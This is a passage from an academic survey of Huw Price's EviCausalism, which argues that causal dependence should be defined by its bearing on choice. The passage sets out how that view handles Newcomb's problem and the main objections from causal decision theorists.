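Price expected that some causal decision theorists would accept EDT's answer to the simple bet but still defend taking both boxes here. They can tell someone who took one box and won the million that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. They cannot say anything similar to someone who bet on tails and won, because she would have won nothing by betting on heads or declining. Price objected that they would still have to explain how CDT can agree with EDT about the simple bet without also recommending one box. The chooser's unconditional credences explain this, because they favour tails in the simple bet (if b is high enough) and both boxes here. Someone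 can therefore consistently trust crystal balls, accept CDT and take both boxes. Price needs his positive account of causation to show that this is a mistake.

### Chance as an expert

That account is modelled on Hall's view of chance. For Hall, no evidence is inadmissible. If a crystal ball shows that a coin will land tails, the chances are unusual, and credence should follow them as usual. Hall describes chance as an expert on what to believe. He calls it an "analyst-expert", who is very good at judging how one piece of evidence bears on another claim, as opposed to a "database-expert", who knows a great deal. People should set their credence in an event equal to its chance given all the evidence they have.

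Price points out that using chances conditional on the evidence would not be enough by itself. Someone might insist that a fair coin's chance of landing tails, conditional on Satan's report, is 50% whatever he whispers. Hall avoids this by holding that part of what makes something a chance is that it gives the right credence for any evidence.

Price proposes that causal dependence, like chance, is an analyst-expert, and that its subject is agent probabilities. According to EviCausalism, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent who cared about B would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B) when calculating V for bringing A about.

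Price thinks that this nearly follows from Hall's view, given the ordinary idea that causing something involves raising its chance. In the version with boxes, Hall would say that the chance of tails is 99% given that the chooser takes one box. She can choose to take one box, so she can raise the chance of tails, which means that tails depends causally on her choice. Newcomb's problem has the same probabilities, so the contents of its opaque box also depend causally on the choice. CDT then agrees with EDT that she should take one box.

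But a high conditional chance does not always give people a way to raise the chance of an outcome. A storm is likely given a low barometer reading, but people can't make one more likely by lowering the needle. Price can answer that this correlation disappears when someone moves the needle freely, whereas the correlation in the Satan case is with free choices. This answer relies on agent probabilities, so his argument depends less on Hall's view of chance than it first seems to.

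### Causal decision theory as a sum

Price summarises his view of the two decision theories in an equation:

CDT = EDT + CP

CP is the principle that causal beliefs should guide a chooser's agent probabilities. The analogy is again with chance. Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory specifies what people should choose given their credences, but not which credences they should have. The Principal Principle helps to specify those, and combining it with Savage's theory gives a rule for choosing directly by the chances. Similarly, EDT specifies what people should choose given their agent probabilities, and CP specifies which agent probabilities they should have given their causal beliefs. CDT combines the two into a rule for choosing directly by causal beliefs. Price describes CDT and EDT as "objective and subjective faces of the same practical coin".

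The equation also explains why CDT is so useful. Most people are bad at working out probabilities, and a causal belief gives them the result in a convenient form. Price compares this to hearing that the thing in the bushes is very dangerous, rather than that it is a large, hungry carnivore with sharp claws. A chocolate lover who knows that chocolate does not cause migraine does not need to work through the statistics.

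Two-boxers will not accept an equation that has EDT as one of its terms. Price and Liu later replaced EDT with a conditional version of Savage's theory that Peter Fishburn published in 1964. In their version, the conditional credences represent how someone is disposed to choose, and supporters of EDT and CDT can disagree about what ought to guide them. This is fairer to two-boxers, but it exposes a difference from chance. Lewis and Hall agree about which credences are rational for someone who has seen a crystal ball, and disagree only about whether to call them chances, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which conditional credences should guide a choice.

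### Two options and a third

Price thinks cases like Newcomb's problem permit two ways of talking about causation, which correspond to Hall's and Lewis's ways of talking about chance. He does not insist that everyone adopt EviCausalism, but he rejects the position in the last column of the table.

| | Revise the judgement | Allow an exception | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Hall: the chances are unusual, and credence follows them | Lewis: the chance is still 50%, but credence should not follow it | Credence in heads stays at 50% despite the crystal ball |
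| Causation | EviCausalism: the choice affects the contents of the box, so CDT says to take one | The choice does not affect the contents, but it is rational to ignore CDT and take one box | The choice does not affect the contents, so take both boxes |

A theory of causal structure does not by itself rule out exceptions. Causal Bayes nets represent causes as arrows in a diagram and relate the arrows to probabilities. BSPS's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* argues that the nets constrain chances, not credences. Even if a decision maker with foreknowledge is certain of the chances, the nets do not imply that they should treat an intervention as evidence only about its effects.

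Price objects to two-boxing because it resembles the position in the last column for chance, which almost everyone finds absurd. He imagines a "table-thumper" who keeps betting on heads in the Chewcomb problem while people who bet on tails get rich. The table-thumper says the tails bettors are irrational because they give up an equal chance of a greater reward. In 2018 Price and Liu knew of nobody who held this view.

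Bourne and Caddick Bourne have since argued that it is viable. Two-boxers already expect to end up poorer than one-boxers and do not think this makes them irrational, so they can consistently be just as stubborn about chance. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think each side in these disputes is right by its own standards and looks absurd by the other's, so no Newcomb problem can show which standard is correct. Few two-boxers are likely to want this defence, since it means betting against a crystal ball they trust. They also do not need it if they follow Gallow and base their choices on how the coin will land.

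### The charge of redefinition

Price expects both sides to suspect a verbal trick. If EviCausalists use "cause" for what everyone else calls evidence, CDT and EDT will agree in name only. His critics, he says, would object that new labels cannot make irrational acts rational. The definition of a Newcomb problem given by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, also requires the chooser to believe that her act will not affect the prediction.

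Price replies that he does not need the word "cause". People may say that the choice has no causal influence on the box, as long as they accept that it is then rational to depart from CDT. Even if Joyce's definition means that the case is no longer a Newcomb problem, the chooser still has to decide how many boxes to take. Price also denies that he is replacing the ordinary idea of a cause with an unrelated one. People normally expect a cause to come before its effect and to be a means of getting it. These two expectations conflict in Newcomb's problem, so people have to give up part of the ordinary idea whichever one they keep.

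Price accepts that the charge would be fair if someone described a realistic situation in which the causal facts were uncontroversial but clearly differed from the agent probabilities. EviCausalism would then only have changed the meaning of "cause". Price thinks that the chocolate lover and the similar case of a smoking gene are not such situations, because a chooser who treats abstaining as evidence of good health has made a mistake about probability. Answering the charge therefore requires settling the earlier dispute about whether Coco's two agent probabilities are equal.

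Gallow's example of two Christmas presents shows how far EviCausalism departs from ordinary judgements. One present contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, and Santa has already decided which child gets which. A reliable oracle tells one of the children that whichever present she puts a sticker on contains the toy. Gallow notes that, on Price's view, putting the sticker on her own present causes Santa to have given her the toy. Gallow thinks the sticker affects only what the child can reasonably believe. If she paid $90 to put it on her own present, anyone who had seen inside the presents would think she had wasted the money, whichever one held the toy. Price would disagree, because he thinks she would not have received the toy if she had put the sticker on the other present.

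### Lewis's demand

Price's remaining argument uses one of Lewis's own demands against him. Some philosophers explain chance by special relations between properties, which they take to be basic features of the world. Lewis told them to "play fair in naming your whatnots". He said they could believe in whatever they liked, but should not call it chance until they had shown how knowing about it could constrain rational credence. He could see how knowledge of frequencies and symmetries might do this, but not how knowledge of a special relation could.

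Price makes the same demand of objectivists about causation. They should not call anything causation until they have shown how knowing about it could constrain rational deliberation. EviCausalism easily meets this demand, because it defines causal dependence by its bearing on choice. Price doubts that Lewis's own account of causation does. If Lewis could have explained why his kind of causation should guide choice, he could have used that explanation against one-boxers, but he thought the two sides were deadlocked.

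Gallow offers an apparent explanation, which is that an act is worth choosing for the desirable things it would bring about, and CDT measures how much of that value to expect. For Price, this only moves the dispute to what an act would bring about. EviCausalists hold that someone who took one box and won would have received only $1,000 if she had taken both. The causal decision theorist has to show, without assuming that CDT is correct, why she should base her choice on the opposite judgement.

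However, Lewis's demand may be too weak to settle the matter. Price takes it to require only an explanation of why causation matters to choice in normal cases. He has to read it this way because Lewis's account of chance breaks the link with credence when someone has a crystal ball, so the account would fail Lewis's own test if the test covered every case. A causal decision theorist who can explain why farmers should not push barometer needles might then also pass the test, and could still take both boxes.

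## When Price's view says to take one box

Price's advice depends on the version of Newcomb's problem. If Satan can really see the future, the chooser should take one box. If he relies on the kind of evidence that real predictors use, she should take both, as CDT recommends.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box end up richer than people who take both, averaging $990,000 against $11,000 with the payoffs given earlier. Philosophers call the argument that one-boxing is therefore rational "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis.

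Price quotes the standard reply from Joyce. A one-boxer who has won the million must believe that she "would have gotten it whatever she did", so her choice cost her $1,000.

Price thinks that supporters of EDT should not accept this. On his account of causation, the contents of the box depend on her choice, so she would have received only $1,000 if she had taken both. Like Joyce, he means this as a claim about what her act would have brought about.

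But Price cannot argue this way in every case. It would be absurd to tell Coco, the chocolate lover, that he would have escaped the pre-migraine state by abstaining. Price needs to distinguish the two cases in a way that causalists (supporters of CDT) can accept.

### Assigning people at random

Price's test is to imagine that a random device makes the choice, assigning half the players to take one box and half to take both. The organisers pay everyone enough to make playing worthwhile. Price asks which group ends up richer. If the predictor is a seer who foresees what the device will do, the one-box group still ends up far richer. Causalists can agree, because this concerns only how much each group gets.

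The result is different for chocolate. If a device decided who ate it, the pre-migraine state would be equally common among eaters and abstainers. Both groups would get migraines equally often, and the abstainers would also miss out on the chocolate, so Coco should eat it.

A realistic predictor studies people's habits or brains, so it can't foresee what a random device will do. If such a device decides who takes one box and who takes both, the opaque box is full equally often in the two groups. The two-box group is then $1,000 richer on average, so Price advises taking both.

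Price therefore rejects the simplest form of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. People who freely take one box when facing a realistic predictor may well end up richer than two-boxers, but he still advises taking both. He counts their riches as a reason to take one box only if people who took one box by chance would also get rich.

The test resembles a drug trial in which researchers assign treatments at random so that patients' earlier characteristics do not influence which treatment they get. People normally take a difference between the groups as evidence that the treatment works. This gives Price some support in the case of the seer, because a causalist has to explain why the same inference fails there.

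### Why a free choice resembles a random one

In real life nobody assigns Coco to eat or abstain, so Price has to show that Coco's agent probabilities are still the same as they would be in the random game. One option is to treat it as a basic fact that people see their own free acts as uncaused. Price finds this idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called his present action an "ultimate contingency". But Price would like to explain why people see their acts this way.

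Price's explanation begins with the authority people have over their own decisions. A friend may predict that Coco will eat, but Coco cannot treat that as settled, because he can still decide not to. Price concludes that while Coco is deciding, he has no credence about what he will do. Ismael makes a similar point by comparing decisions to promises. Someone who says "I promise" makes it true that she has promised, so she does not need evidence that she has.

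Price takes a slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Rabinowicz opposes the view, which he attributes mainly to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. The view conflicts with ordinary experience, since someone still considering a job offer may be fairly sure that she will accept it. Joyce defends CDT using a weaker view, that people have beliefs about their own free acts and that these beliefs are evidence for their own truth.

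The next step is known as the *bilking* argument. Suppose Coco knew he was in the pre-migraine state and believed that people in that state always eat chocolate. He could refute this belief by abstaining. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Dummett used the same reasoning to argue that someone can coherently believe in affecting the past only if she cannot find out, before acting, whether the earlier event happened. Price generalises this to any correlation, arguing that a free deliberator cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she might "in principle" know before she decides.

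Much depends on what "in principle" covers. If it covers anything that someone could discover, Coco must ignore the correlation with the pre-migraine state, because a doctor could test for it. But someone could also look inside the opaque box, so the chooser would have to ignore that correlation too and take both boxes. If it covers only what the chooser herself can find out, she need not ignore the correlation with the sealed box, but neither must Coco ignore his if he has no access to a test. To use "in principle" to separate the cases, Price would have to add that nobody could look inside the box before the choice. The random test separates them without this addition, so his advice depends more on the test than on the bilking argument.

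### Correlations that survive

Price would count a correlation that survives random assignment as causal, despite the objection that it might not be, because he thinks causal dependence just is the dependence that remains from a deliberator's point of view. He adds that people who refuse to call the correlation causal still have to admit that it makes the one-box group rich.

Leslie (1991) describes a possible example in which he has an exact double in the other half of the universe. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone here, because his double is certain to throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is not true causation but is just as good for getting things done. Price could accept this description, because he cares about the choice, not the word "cause".

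Causalists disagree with him about the choice. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, points out that they recommend the same choice whether or not anyone can predict it. That the correlation survives therefore gives them no reason to take one box, and calling it causal begs the question against them. But even without that label, Price can still challenge them to explain why a chooser should ignore a correlation that makes even people who take one box by chance richer.

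Quantum physics may provide real cases. When physicists measure certain pairs of particles far apart, the results are correlated in ways that are hard to explain by ordinary causes. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about these correlations. One is that nothing at either detector influences, or shares a cause with, anything at the other. For three of the eight, they construct bets on the detector readings where CDT's advice conflicts with the observed statistics and EDT's follows them. They argue that even a little credence in any of these three is a strong reason to reject CDT, but concede that the conflict does not arise on the many-worlds interpretation.

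Price could respond that a correlation with freely chosen detector settings is causal, so CDT agrees with the statistics. Ahmed and Caulton think it is unclear what would make a causal decision theory attractive if it never differed from EDT. Price answers, as he did earlier, that causal beliefs are useful because they save people from having to work out the probabilities.

### Saying "Click!"

Price and Liu develop the challenge to causalists from an example Dummett published in 1954. Dummett imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for several months and finds no ordinary explanation. He thinks it would then be rational to say "Click!" to keep bills away, even though the sender posted the letter the day before.

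Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by supposing that each "Click!" costs tuppence. Whatever is in the envelope, Dummett would be tuppence better off if he kept quiet. But if his bills used to average more than tuppence per envelope, he saves money by saying "Click!"

In 1954 Dummett called the connection "quasi-causation", because he thought a cause has to start a process leading to its effect. By 1964 he was writing about backwards causation and bringing about the past. He changed only what he called the connection, and thought throughout that it made sense to act on it.

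Under CDT, Dummett should pay if saying "Click!" prevents bills and keep quiet if it does not. Causalists therefore have to decide whether it does, and Price and Liu argue that both ways of deciding cause trouble. If causalists use a criterion that does not refer to rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come later than their effects, they have to explain why someone who wants fewer bills should care about it. If they let rational choice determine what counts as a cause, Dummett cannot use CDT to decide whether to pay, because he has to know whether paying is rational before he can know whether it prevents bills.

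Claims about what would have happened face the same difficulty. In a later story by Dummett, Smith opens two boxes and finds £10 in each. Smith says that opening only one would have given him £10. Jones replies that the psychologist who filled the boxes would then have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought that Smith's claim probably fitted ordinary usage better but had no bearing on what to do. Price and Liu think he should have supported Jones. Ordinary judgements of rationality also depend on claims like Smith's, so Dummett cannot dismiss these claims and still keep those judgements.

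Price and Liu also sort cases in a new way. An imaginary supporter of EDT called Devi begins by preferring one box, or its equivalent, and invites causalists to show, without using disputed causal claims, that this choice will not leave her better off. They can do this for a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, because people who gave up smoking for the sake of good news would get cancer just as often. Devi then changes her mind about that case, but she still takes one box where causalists cannot show that it won't benefit her.

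This method does not always seem to agree with the random test. If a brain scan can detect a settled policy of taking one box, Devi will get rich by having that policy. People assigned to one box by a device would gain nothing from it, so by Price's 2012 test she should take both.

### Causalist answers

Jack Spencer, in *Arif Ahmed (ed.) Classical Philosophical Arguments*, suggests how causalists could explain why causation matters to choice. They could say that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected *actual value*, meaning the value she would get if she chose it. Taking both boxes always has $1,000 more actual value than taking one, provided the choice does not affect the contents. Price and Liu would dispute that condition, and Spencer leaves open whether causalists can defend a causal account of actual value. But he adds that EDT conflicts with maximising expected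 actual value even without such an account. So Price would have to reject the rule itself, even though it is plausible.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells instead attacks the argument from riches. In his example, an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who always takes one box will be much richer than a green-eyed person who always takes both, but only because the blue-eyed person has better opportunities. Wells thinks one-boxers are in the same position if the predictor looks for some feature of their brains. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz compares the argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

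Price can agree with all of this, since random assignment would not make anyone rich in these cases. He and Schwarz disagree about the seer. Schwarz compares only people who face the same box contents, because he regards the contents as outside the chooser's control. Price denies that they are. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral justification for comparing people this way, but thinks his opponents have none either. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causalist conclude that creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it, is a sign of rationality.

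Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, proposes a different standard of equal opportunity. As Spencer explains it, a chooser has an opportunity to get a prize if her confidence of getting it depends on what she intends to do. By this standard, everyone who faces a fallible predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers do better with them. Spencer objects that we could then improve poor people's opportunities just by deluding them into believing that hard work would make them rich.

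### Making evidential choosers poor

Causalists have also looked for cases in which EDT makes people poorer. In 2008 Frank Arntzenius proposed one about baseball, which Wells describes. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the bettor will win. Whatever the announcement, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. But always betting on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents a game, while always betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents.

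In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Dummett's conditions for believing that one can affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong group of bets. Wells agrees that the example fails. Among bettors who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always do better.

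Wells designed his own example to avoid this reply. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The chooser can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor who controls a light predicts whether she will pay. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and leaves it off if the box contains the bill and he expects her to pay. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide whether to turn it on. The table gives the average results if he is never wrong.

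| | Light on | Light off | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $3,000 for the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Takes the box free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

Someone who follows EDT will pay for the box once she has seen the light, whether it is on or off. If she foresees this, she will pay to avoid seeing the light, and Wells sets that fee at $2,000. She then takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. Someone who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described any single decision problem for which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

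The example also creates a difficulty for Price's test. Suppose the predictor is a seer and a random device decides who pays. Among people who have seen the same light, payers end up $333 richer, but among all players, payers end up $3,000 poorer. So the test gives opposite results before and after people look at the light. EviCausalism seems to imply that paying has no effect on the contents until the chooser looks, and then makes the cheque more likely. An objectivist has a simpler explanation. The light depends on both the contents and the prediction, so the two are correlated among people who have seen the same light, even if neither influences the other. This is a better example than Leslie's of a correlation that passes the test without being causal.

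### Price's verdicts from 1986 to 2018

Wells lists Price's 1986 paper among attempts to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes, whereas Price's 2012 article recommends one box when the predictor is a seer. Price's description of his earlier work makes this look less like a change of mind. He cites the 1986 and 1991 papers as versions of the Tickle Defence, which concerns cases like Coco's, and his advice about those cases is the same in 2012. He also cites the 1991 paper and a 1993 paper on Ramsey for the view that causal reasoning recommends one box wherever evidential reasoning really does. On this account, he already held the main idea of EviCausalism in 1991.

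He therefore seems to have extended his view to a stronger version of the problem rather than reversed it. The larger change is in how he decides which correlations to ignore. In 1986 he appealed to what choosers know about their own reasons, in 2012 to random assignment, and in 2018 to whether causalists can explain why Devi won't get rich.

### The limits Price admits

Price does not claim to have solved every such puzzle. EviCausalism implies that causal dependence and agent probabilities go together, but it cannot be used to work out what they are in a particular case. Random assignment is the best guide, though he accepts that it can mislead. An unknown common cause might affect both the random device and the prediction. Using the device might also change the outcome, as it would in Nozick's original problem, where the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

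Price is also unsure what to say if both boxes are transparent. A chooser who can see the million could make the prediction false by taking both boxes, so she will find it hard to believe both that the prediction is reliable and that she is free to choose. Price thinks the same puzzle arises in a supposed case of causation where someone knows the effect before deciding whether to produce it. He thinks EviCausalism reduces the two puzzles to one but does not solve it.

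The last limit is that EviCausalism requires people to see their acts as uncaused, at least while they are deciding. Price accepts that this ties causation to free will, and that his view would have a problem if free will turned out to be an illusion but causation did not.
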